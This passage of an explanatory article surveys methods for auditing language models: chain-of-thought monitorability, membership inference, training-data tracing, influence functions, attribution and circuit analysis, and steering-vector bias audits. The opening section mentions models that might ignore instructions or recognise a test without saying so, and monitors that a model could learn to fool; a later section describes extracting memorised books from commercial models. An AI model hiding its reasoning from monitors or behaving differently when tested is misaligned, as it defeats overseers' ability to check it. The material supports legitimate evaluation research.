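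The fitted curve is also shallow. If t is the time a person needs in minutes, the log-odds that Astra succeeds are

log(p / (1 − p)) = −0.554 × ln(t / 18.7)

This gives a success rate of 50% on problems that take people 18.7 minutes and about 34% on one-hour problems, but it reaches 80% only on problems of about a minute and a half. A horizon of 20 or 30 minutes therefore doesn't mean that Astra can reliably do half an hour of human work without written reasoning. All three estimates still show a large jump from earlier models. On one set of competition problems, accuracy without written reasoning rose from 39% for GPT-5.5 to 77% for Astra.

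Another result from the same work shows why the length of a text is an imperfect guide to how much it reveals. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, with no other help, raised Astra's accuracy on those problems by another 12 points. The extra tokens let the model compute more without putting any of that computation into words. Lanham and colleagues tried meaningless filler in 2023 and found no benefit.

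OpenAI does not offer Astra with its reasoning turned off, but outsiders could still make this estimate. They told the model to answer at once, set its reasoning effort to low and confirmed that it used no reasoning tokens. But they would have had few ways to tell if a model ignored such an instruction, or recognised the test without saying so in its written output.

In a post reported by The Stack, OpenAI's Tomek Korbak wrote that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now". OpenAI is looking into monitoring activations instead, and natural language autoencoders might translate those activations into readable text. Some evidence also suggests that developers can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output.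 This stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no opportunity to learn how to fool one. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, and there were also gains in ordinary models. It is unknown whether this would work on a model as capable as Astra.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed tracking the problem through a model's design as well as its text. It wants companies to report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including unreleased ones. This is roughly the number of computing steps a model can perform in a row without passing through readable text. Outside evaluators would verify the reports, possibly without seeing the designs. Redwood suggests that interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements could be enough.

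## Tracing an answer to training data

If a user asks when the Space Needle was built and attaches no documents, editing the prompt won't reveal where the model got the date, because it came from the training data. People ask several questions about that data, and each requires different access. A publisher who wants to know whether a particular article was in it needs log-probabilities and, in practice, a second model for comparison. A reader who wants to know where the words of the answer appear in the training data needs that data but not the model. A researcher who wants to know which examples made the model answer as it did needs both the training data and the model.

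### Was this text in the training data?

Training a model on a text raises the probability the model assigns to that text. The simplest form of membership inference therefore averages the log-probabilities the model assigns to a text's tokens and treats a high average as a sign that the model trained on the text. But some texts score high because they are easy to predict. A standard rental contract will usually score higher than an unusual poem, even if only the poem was in the training data.

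A reference model, ideally one trained in the same way but without the text, removes much of this effect:

reference ratio = mean log-probability under the tested model − mean log-probability under the reference model

If the poem averages −3.10 under the tested model and −3.15 under the reference, its ratio is 0.05. A contract that averages −1.20 under both has a ratio of zero.

Membership inference tests that don't use a reference model once appeared to work well, with AUROCs of about 0.8. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains that those evaluations used the model's training cutoff date to separate texts it had seen from texts it hadn't, so a test could succeed by recognising newer topics. When both groups of texts come from the same source, these tests often barely beat guessing.

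Hayes and colleagues examined whether a stronger test would do better. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with up to a billion parameters each, on random halves of large sets of web text, so any given text was in the training data of some models but not others. Even with 128 reference models per test, the AUROC stayed below 0.7 for every model trained with a single pass through a typical amount of data. For one small model, training with two passes through half the data raised the AUROC from 0.620 to 0.744.

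Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how faint a trace one document leaves in a model. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which publishes the model's training data, recipe and intermediate checkpoints. They repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of its training with some documents swapped in. For each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they chose at random which one the model trained on. As the ideal reference, they used AI2's own run, which had the same data in the same order apart from the swaps.

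A document that the model saw once gained 0.0221 more in mean log-probability than its partner, which makes its tokens about 2% more probable on average. The table shows how well different tests detected this difference in 4,832 pairs. The last column gives the number of pairs each test needs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on a whole collection.

| Reference model | AUROC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
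|---|---|---|
| None (mean log-probability) | 0.519 | – |
| None (best method tried) | 0.566 | – |
| Published checkpoint from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Model trained on the original data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| AI2's matching run | 0.767 | 13 |

Even with the ideal reference, the ratio identified only 3.8% of the documents the model had trained on when it wrongly flagged 1% of the others. If the model had trained on 1 in 500 candidates, more than 99% of the flags would be wrong.

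Collections are easier because weak signals add up. The difference between the two documents in a pair averaged 0.0221 with a standard deviation of 0.0309, a ratio of about 0.71. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of pairs is roughly

((1.64 + 0.84) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.2

which rounds up to 13. A publisher with thousands of articles has more than enough text, but it also needs similar articles that the model did not train on. In the experiment, physics and computing papers from the arXiv website gained 0.0421 even when they stayed out of the training data, probably because many similar papers went in. Training on a paper itself added only another 0.0232. A publisher who compared its articles with unrelated text could easily mistake training on similar articles for training on its own.

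Repetition also improves detection. At the same false-alarm rate, the test caught 79% of papers that appeared eight times in training, though this figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

Reciting a long passage is much stronger evidence of what a model was trained on. Suppose, generously, that a model that had never seen a novel could still guess each next token correctly half the time. Its chance of reproducing 100 tokens in a row would be 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Unless the prompt or a search tool supplied the passage, the training data must have contained it in some form. But recitation does not show which source the passage came from, since a famous paragraph may have come from a review that quotes it.

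*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that some of Meta's Llama models had memorised large parts of certain books, and rebuilt one highly memorised book from a single opening prompt. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models on fourteen books and recovered near-verbatim text, although the output often drifted from the original after part of the first chapter. Repeatedly asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to continue typically cost less than a dollar. The paper calls its results a loose lower bound on what the models had memorised, so a model's failure to recite a book is weak evidence that it hasn't memorised it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how easily membership inference detected it.

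### Where else do the answer's words occur?

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the complete training data of AI2's OLMo models for word-for-word matches with an answer. The 32-billion-parameter model's training data contains 4.6 trillion tokens, far too many to scan for each request. The system instead uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. If the whole phrase is missing, one of the two entries next to where it would be shares the longest possible opening with it. The system therefore needs only one lookup from each position in the answer to find the longest matches.

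Many of these matches are everyday phrases. To filter them out, OLMoTrace multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which favours long and unusual wording. It keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives higher scores for shared words, especially rare ones. Tracing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

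None of these steps uses the model's weights. If a person had typed the same answer to the same prompt, OLMoTrace would return the same documents. A match therefore cannot show that a document caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn users against reading it that way. In one of their examples, OLMo solved a competition problem that involved choosing 4 things from 10. Its calculation that there are 210 ways to do this appears verbatim in the training data. The model may have memorised that calculation or learned the method from many other problems.

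Exact matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name splits a match in two. OLMoTrace performed much worse than a method designed for the task on passages longer than 15 tokens.

### Which examples changed the model?

An evaluator could find causes by removing one training example, retraining the model and checking whether the answer changes. Doing this for every example would take millions or even billions of training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model instead. Let L(q) be the loss on the answer, which is minus its log-probability, and let L(z) be the loss on training example z:

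influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The training gradient, ∇L(z), lists how fast the loss on the training example changes as each weight changes. The test gradient, ∇L(q), does the same for the answer. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Removing the example would shift the weights in a direction that makes the example less probable, but the rest of the data would limit the shift. Multiplying the training gradient by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, gives this shift, up to a constant, and the test gradient converts it into a change in the loss on the answer. A positive score means removing the example would make the answer less probable.

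Suppose a model has two weights and a test gradient of (1, 1). Example A has the gradient (2, 0) and example B has (0, 1). The loss has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second. A's influence is 2/4 = 0.5 and B's is 1/0.5 = 2. Without the Hessian, which accounts for curvature, the scores would be 2 and 1, and A would rank higher. B has more influence because the other data do little to constrain the second weight.

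The exact calculation is infeasible for a large model. With 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. It may also have no inverse, because some changes to the weights do not change the loss. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which it rarely does. Most methods therefore replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix and add a small constant along the diagonal so that an inverse exists. EK-FAC, a widely used approximation, treats each layer separately and builds its part of the matrix from two much smaller ones. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which also compresses each gradient into a shorter vector.

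Storage is another obstacle, since evaluators want to save the training gradients and reuse them for new questions. For a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the gradient of a single example takes up 62 gigabytes. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) cuts this to about 116 kilobytes by choosing the most informative directions and storing little more than a plus or minus sign for each.

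### Checking the scores by retraining

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied to prompts, comes from research on training data. The evaluator removes a random subset of the training examples, often 1%, retrains the model and records its loss on the answer, then repeats this with many other random subsets. As with prompts, the LDS is the rank correlation between the recorded losses and those predicted by summing the attribution scores.

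*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on GPT-2, an early, small language model, using 50 test texts and 400 retrained models.

| Method | Needs, besides the training data | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | the full training run, repeatable step by step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | several checkpoints from training | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | the final weights | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | the final weights | 0.184 |

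*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the effect of each training example by differentiating backwards through every step of training. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, which has about two billion parameters, and removed random 1% subsets of the fine-tuning data. MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.97, while EK-FAC and another established method, TRAK, did no better than guessing. MAGIC was much more accurate because it doesn't approximate the Hessian.

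Tracing each answer takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The predictions apply to one particular model, with the starting weights and the order of the data held fixed, and they become less accurate as the evaluator removes more data. Both language-model results concern fine-tuning, but models learn most of their facts in pretraining. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed for large batches of answers by differentiating weighted mixtures of them and estimating the individual results. They tested this on a language model with 92 million parameters.

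Attribution methods usually get weaker checks on larger models. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on biosecurity text and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most helped it answer biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This is good evidence that the top of the ranking was right, but little evidence about the rest. Retraining their largest models would have taken too much compute, so Heo and colleagues measured how closely their compressed scores matched EK-FAC's. High agreement means that the compression loses little, but the compressed scores still include any errors EK-FAC makes.

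### Influential examples that don't state the answer

Chang and colleagues traced facts in an 8-billion-parameter model through all 160 billion tokens of its pretraining data. They also compared TrackStar with BM25 on a set of Wikipedia sentences. BM25 was better at finding sentences that state a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding sentences that affect the model. The team tested this effect by training the model for one more step on each sentence and measuring how much the answer's probability rose.

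In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) examined what the influential sentences contain. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences relevant to certain facts, then studied the facts that only the first model had learned. For each fact, they used a method related to EK-FAC to rank sentences by influence. Of the top ten sentences for each fact, only 19% mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Some paired "capital of" with a different country or named neither part.

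Influence functions compare gradients, so they can link two differently worded texts that push the same weights in the same direction. For example, "Peru governs from Lima" might strengthen the weights that help a model complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", even though the two sentences share no words.

An odd-looking result can also be a mistake. Sindlinger and colleagues found many fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." near the top of the rankings, which they attribute to a scaling step that gives too much weight to short texts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found a more basic fault in TRAK. They taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, so that only their own documents could be the source. TRAK usually ranked the right document first when each fact had one document, but it recovered fewer than a tenth of the documents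 when each fact had 50, while BM25 continued to do well.

Part of the problem is the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. Its gradient is related to that of the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)), by

∇(usual loss) = (1 − p) × ∇(negative log-odds)

If the model predicts a fact's key word with p = 0.99, the factor 1 − p cuts that word's contribution to the document's score by 99%, and less relevant words dominate. Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. The share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. On a separate set of real facts, they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the log-odds ranking.

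### What outsiders can do with closed models

Verbatim recall is the only one of these methods that outsiders can readily use on the leading closed models. Membership inference requires log-probabilities for a text the evaluator chooses, but commercial APIs provide them only for text the model has just written, if they provide them at all. Membership inference also requires a close reference model, which nobody can train without the developer's data and training methods.

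A company could offer matching for its own models, because Liu and colleagues' software works for any model whose provider holds the full training data. Outsiders can search the web for an answer's wording, but they can't tell whether the model trained on the pages they find. The EU's compulsory data summaries list web domains, not individual pages, so outsiders can't use them to check.

Computing influence functions requires a model's weights and its training data, so only the developer can do it for a closed model. Someone who fine-tunes a model with downloadable weights, such as Llama or Qwen, can trace the new behaviour to their own examples, but can't trace what the model learned in pretraining, because the developer keeps that data private.

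## Attribution by gradients and by intervention inside the model

Someone who has a model's weights but not its training data can study how the model produced a particular answer to a prompt. Gradients estimate the effect of every part of the prompt on the answer at once. Overwriting an activation partway through a run shows how much the answer depends on that activation.

### Scores from gradients

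Let f be the output to explain, such as the log-probability of an answer, and let x₁, x₂ and so on be the numbers in the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. The simplest gradient attribution multiplies each number by its gradient:

gradient times input(i) = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

A token's score is the sum over the numbers in its vector. One forward pass and one backward pass give the scores for every token, whereas leave-one-out needs a separate run for each token.

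A gradient describes the effect of a small change, so it can give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing inputs. For example, if f = x₁ × x₂ with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, then f = 6. The gradient is 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so gradient times input gives each input a score of 6. The scores add up to 12, but raising both inputs from 0 to these values adds only 6 to the output.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which avoids this double counting. The method moves the inputs in a straight line from a baseline x′ to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way:

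IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With a baseline of (0, 0), the inputs at a fraction α of the way along are 2α and 3α. The gradient for x₁ is then 3α, which averages 1.5, so x₁ scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so x₂ scores 3 × 1 = 3. The scores add up to 6, the true change in the output. Integrated gradients always has this property, called completeness:

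Σ IG(i) = f(x) − f(x′)

The total is correct for any baseline, but the split depends on the baseline the evaluator picks. With a baseline of (1, 1), the same function gives scores of 2 and 3. For text, the 2017 paper suggests a baseline of all zeros. A vector of zeros doesn't normally stand for any word, so the path runs through inputs unlike anything in the model's training.

Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies to integrated gradients as well as SHAP. The 2017 paper claimed that integrated gradients was the only method to satisfy certain reasonable conditions, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that it is the only method to satisfy certain other sets of conditions. These proofs don't show that users can answer their questions with the scores.

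### Attention as explanation

Attention weights are even cheaper than gradients because the model computes them anyway. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head divides its attention among the tokens in shares that add up to 1. It is tempting to treat a large share as a sign of importance. But a head's output also depends on the value vectors, which carry the information it takes from each token:

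head output = Σ (attention to token i) × (value vector of token i)

A token that gets 90% of the attention contributes only 0.09 to the answer's logit if its value vector would add 0.1, while a token that gets 10% contributes 0.5 if its value vector would add 5. In later layers, the vector at one token also already contains information from other tokens.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based scores, and that very different attention weights could produce equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. In their tests, which used recurrent networks (an older design), they also constructed alternative attention weights,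 but these performed poorly in a simple diagnostic test. This suggests that the original weights contained useful information, but not that they rank the tokens faithfully. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wants such a ranking would use attention when other methods exist for that purpose.

A recent example supports the critics. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why a language model sometimes uses a word after being told not to. In cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, its attention to the word's mention in the instruction averaged 0.011 when it failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Its attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 for both failures and successes. Nobody could have told the failures from the successes by these averages.

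Attention can give more accurate attributions if the evaluator first learns how much weight to give each head. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* fits one coefficient per head, using the measured effects of deleting random parts of 2,000 training prompts. The resulting scores were about as accurate as those from a linear surrogate fitted to many edits of the prompt being explained, even on a model where a plain average over heads did badly. They were also consistently more accurate than a score based on the size of the gradient. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes, so it saves computation over a method that uses 32 edits per answer only after roughly 2,000 answers.

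### Gradients and perturbations compared

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to compare gradient and attention scores with perturbation methods, which measure the effects of edits directly. They used a soft version of the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests, in which the evaluator randomly blanks token vectors instead of deleting the top tokens. In the sufficiency test, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being kept.

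Huang and Chan found a serious flaw in the earlier form of this test, in which a method could do better by giving high scores to everything. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and got 0.132 for sufficiency, while integrated gradients kept 18 and got 0.089. Huang and Chan therefore rescaled the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of tokens, and combined the results for shares from 5% to 95%.

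The table averages Huang and Chan's corrected results over the two models, and higher is better. Value Zeroing blanks a token's value vectors inside the model. ReAGent replaces words with alternatives from a second model, and Huang and Chan ran it in a reduced form because it is slow. Grad-ELLM, their own method, combines gradients with attention. The last column leaves out BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

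| Method | Type | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Comprehensiveness without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | gradient | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | gradient | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Grad-ELLM | gradient and attention | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Last-layer attention | attention | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Value Zeroing | perturbation | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| ReAGent | perturbation | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
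| Random | – | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Neither gradients nor perturbations are clearly more accurate. Most methods beat random scores on sufficiency by similar margins. Gradients' apparent lead on comprehensiveness comes from one model, which had far larger scores on BoolQ than on any other dataset. Without BoolQ, gradient times input is barely better than random. Huang and Chan also report that most methods beat random scores only when the test keeps more than about half the tokens.

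In the timings from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, a backward pass took roughly three or four times as long as a forward pass, so computing one gradient takes much less time than running 32 edited prompts. But integrated gradients needs a backward pass at every point along its path. With the 16 points that Huang and Chan used, it would probably take longer than the 32 edits.

### Activation patching

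Input scores don't show which parts of the model contributed to the output. Activation patching tests this by copying an activation from one run into another. Suppose the prompt is "When Ann and Tom left the shop, Tom handed a pear to". The model should continue with "Ann", and the evaluator measures m, the logit of "Ann" minus the logit of "Tom".

1. Run the model on this clean prompt and save every activation. Say m = 3.
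2. Run it on a corrupted prompt in which Ann hands over the pear, so the right answer is "Tom". Say m = −3.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head with the output saved from the clean run. Say m = 1.5.

The head restored 4.5 points of the 6-point difference between the first two runs, so it carries much of the information about who is giving the pear to whom. The evaluator repeats the third step for every other head and feed-forward block.

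Researchers can also patch a corrupted activation into the clean run, which tests whether a component is necessary. Restoring a clean activation in the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can disagree. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which backup heads took over when researchers disabled an important head. The necessity test would then underestimate what that head normally does.

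Testing everything this way is slow. One of the models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied has only 1.4 billion parameters, but 80,581 connections between its components, and each connection needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · ∂m/∂(activation)

The gradient comes from the corrupted run, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors element by element and summing the results. The formula assumes that m changes linearly with the activation, which is often a poor approximation. A slower variant, based on integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two runs.

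### How faithful is a circuit?

Researchers use these effects to find circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces a particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name. To test one, the evaluator ablates everything outside it, which means replacing those activations with ones that lack the relevant information. With m as the score:

faithfulness = (circuit score − ablated score) / (full score − ablated score)

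The full score comes from the intact model, and the ablated score from a model with every component ablated. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that make the right answer less likely.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods of this kind. It uses four open-weight models and tests them on choosing names, arithmetic and two sorts of multiple-choice question. Larger circuits are usually more faithful, so *MIB* measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. One of its two summary scores is the area between the curve of faithfulness against size and a faithfulness of 1, where zero is best. *MIB* also includes a small model trained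 to have a known circuit, and measures how well each method ranks that circuit's connections above the rest.

The table gives some of the results for choosing names. Attribution patching appears three times because its results depend on the replacement activations and on how it computes the gradient.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, distance | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, distance | Known circuit, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
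| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, changed prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, average activation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, changed prompt | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

Surprisingly, exact patching does much worse than its approximations in two of the three columns. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also measures each connection alone, which can mislead when connections work together. In the example f = x₁ × x₂, replacing either input with zero lowers the output by 6. Replacing both also lowers it by 6, although the two separate effects add up to 12.

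The results depend heavily on the choice of replacement activation. In GPT-2, using an average activation instead of one from a changed prompt increases the distance from 0.03 to 0.29. However, the benchmark scores circuits with activations from changed prompts, which favors methods that do the same, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. On the known circuit, where methods are scored against the right answer, the average activation does slightly better.

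*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation, including the replacement value, the token positions and whether to cut components or single connections. No two of the earlier studies it compares made all the same choices. Many evaluations keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including ones that the discovery method rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this choice raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

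Even the ranking of methods can change from one test to another. Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall in the benchmark, but when Bayat Makou and colleagues tried it on a copying task with circuits of a fixed size, it recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy on most of their models. A slower method called ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the output after each removal, recovered 79% to 99%. They explain that ranking connections separately can select pieces that don't join up. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, found that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects worked well.

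### Many circuits for one behaviour

Articles often refer to "the circuit" for a task, which implies that there is only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same results through different intermediate steps, so an explanation of the network should identify which steps it uses.

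The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and 85 different circuits in it reproduced XOR perfectly. Each circuit had on average about 536 valid interpretations as a sequence of logical steps. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose states matched each algorithm's steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

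The problem got worse as the networks grew. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, probably because it left less spare capacity. Selecting the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar in language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a word from earlier in a sequence, using either common or rare words. The circuits for common and rare words differed, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. Repeating the extraction with words of the same frequency also produced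 different circuits. These results suggest that the models did not handle rare words in a special way. As a check, the researchers trained small models to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different variants of one task sometimes overlapped little and worked poorly on each other's examples, which it treats as evidence that models use several mechanisms within a task. This result is compatible with the previous one, despite seeming to contradict it, because changing the form of the task may alter the computation even if changing how common the words are does not. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by testing each circuit on the other's examples, but not by comparing diagrams of the two.

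Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same behaviour depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or change a behaviour may be satisfied with any circuit that works. An auditor who wants to report how a model reached a decision has a harder problem, since another auditor could present a different, equally well-supported account.

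### What attribution graphs leave out

Heads and feed-forward blocks often serve several functions, so a circuit built from them can be hard to interpret. An attribution graph instead uses features, the simpler patterns that a sparse autoencoder or similar network learns to find in activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that features describe activations in isolation, while circuits show how components interact across layers. An attribution graph shows how features interact on a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and each arrow shows how much one feature adds to another or to the answer.

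Features never reconstruct an activation perfectly, and the part they miss enters the graph as error nodes that nobody can interpret. If interpretable features contribute 1.4 to a node and errors contribute 0.6, 30% of that node is unexplained.

The usual construction also holds the attention weights fixed at their values for the prompt. The graph then shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to the token it came from. In the pear example, most of the task is attending to "Ann" rather than "Tom". Huang and Chan similarly test attributions both with attention fixed and with attention free to change. Fixing attention isolates the effect of the tokens' content and leaves out the effect of changes in attention.

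A graph for one prompt may not apply to another. Bayat Makou and colleagues list as an open question whether circuits built from features have as many equally good alternatives as circuits built from components.

### Varying a concept inside the model

An auditor may not need to understand a model's whole mechanism. For example, a bank that uses a model to assess loans mainly needs to know whether an applicant's gender affects the result. The usual black-box test changes "male" to "female" in the application and compares the answers. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, instead change the model's internal representation of gender and keep the text the same.

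The researchers first run the model on sentences with varying amounts of gendered language and use its output probabilities to measure how strongly it associates each sentence with women or men. They then average the activations, relative to those for neutral sentences, using these strengths as weights. The result is the steering vector v, a direction that represents gender. They choose the layer where the vector works best and scale it so that coefficients from −1 to 1 cover the model's normal range, from masculine to feminine.

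For the audit, they remove any stated gender from the application. They then change the activation h at the chosen layer:

new h = h − (the part of h along v) + λv

The subtraction removes any gender information that the model picked up from the rest of the text, and λv adds a controlled amount. The sensitivity score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's output at 11 values of λ from −1 to 1. A model passes if the slope is close enough to zero. A slope of −5 means that moving from neutral to the feminine end lowers the output by 5 percentage points.

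The study simulated four kinds of decision. In the judicial task, the model decided whether to convict a defendant, and whether to impose a death sentence, from a single utterance in African American Language or White Mainstream English. The other tasks were credit scoring for 1,000 German loan applicants, university admissions, and medical exam questions. The study tested three general open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three specialised models for law, finance and medicine.

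On admissions and medical questions, both the black-box test and steering mostly showed differences below 1 point, so steering doesn't indicate bias on every task. The two methods' results differed on the other two tasks. In credit scoring, stating the applicant's gender changed Llama 3.1's rate of "bad credit" predictions by only 0.7 points, but the steering score was −5.1, to the disadvantage of men. For Saul-7B, the legal model, conviction rates differed by 2.9 points between the dialects, while steering towards the Black end of the race direction gave a score of 19.7.

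Steering could produce effects that no real credit application would. To check for this, the researchers returned to black-box testing and added first names to the applications, using US records of how many girls and boys received each name. The table shows the gender bias in percentage points. Negative values mean the model rated men as bad risks more often than women.

| Model | Stated gender | Steering | Steering, second dataset | Names almost exclusive to one sex | Names over 90% one sex |
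|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.82 | −4.26 | −1.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −0.93 | −2.94 | −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −1.78 | −0.91 | −1.03 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.10 | −3.66 | −2.15 | −1.84 | −0.44 |

For Llama 3.1, strongly gendered names revealed nearly as much bias as steering did. For the finance model, they showed bias in the same direction as steering, whereas stating the gender had shown the opposite. These results are good evidence that steering detected a real dependence. But the effect shrinks quickly when the test includes slightly less gendered names, so steering seems to measure something close to the worst case. The results also show that an evaluator with only black-box access could have found the bias by choosing better edits.

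Another check was whether steering disturbed anything besides gender. The first-order Sobol' index measures how much of the variation in a model's output comes from one input, such as credit history:

Sobol' index = variance of the average output as that input changes / total variance of the output

For each model's five most influential inputs, steering changed the indices by at most 0.01, stating the gender by up to 0.02, and adding names by up to 0.07.

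The evidence on race is weaker. Cyberey and colleagues built a second race vector from texts in which people wrote as members of different racial groups. Its scores always had the same sign as the first vector's, but Saul-7B's conviction score fell from 19.7 to 4.6. They attribute the drop to the vectors coming from different layers and having different scales. They did not repeat the name test on the judicial task.

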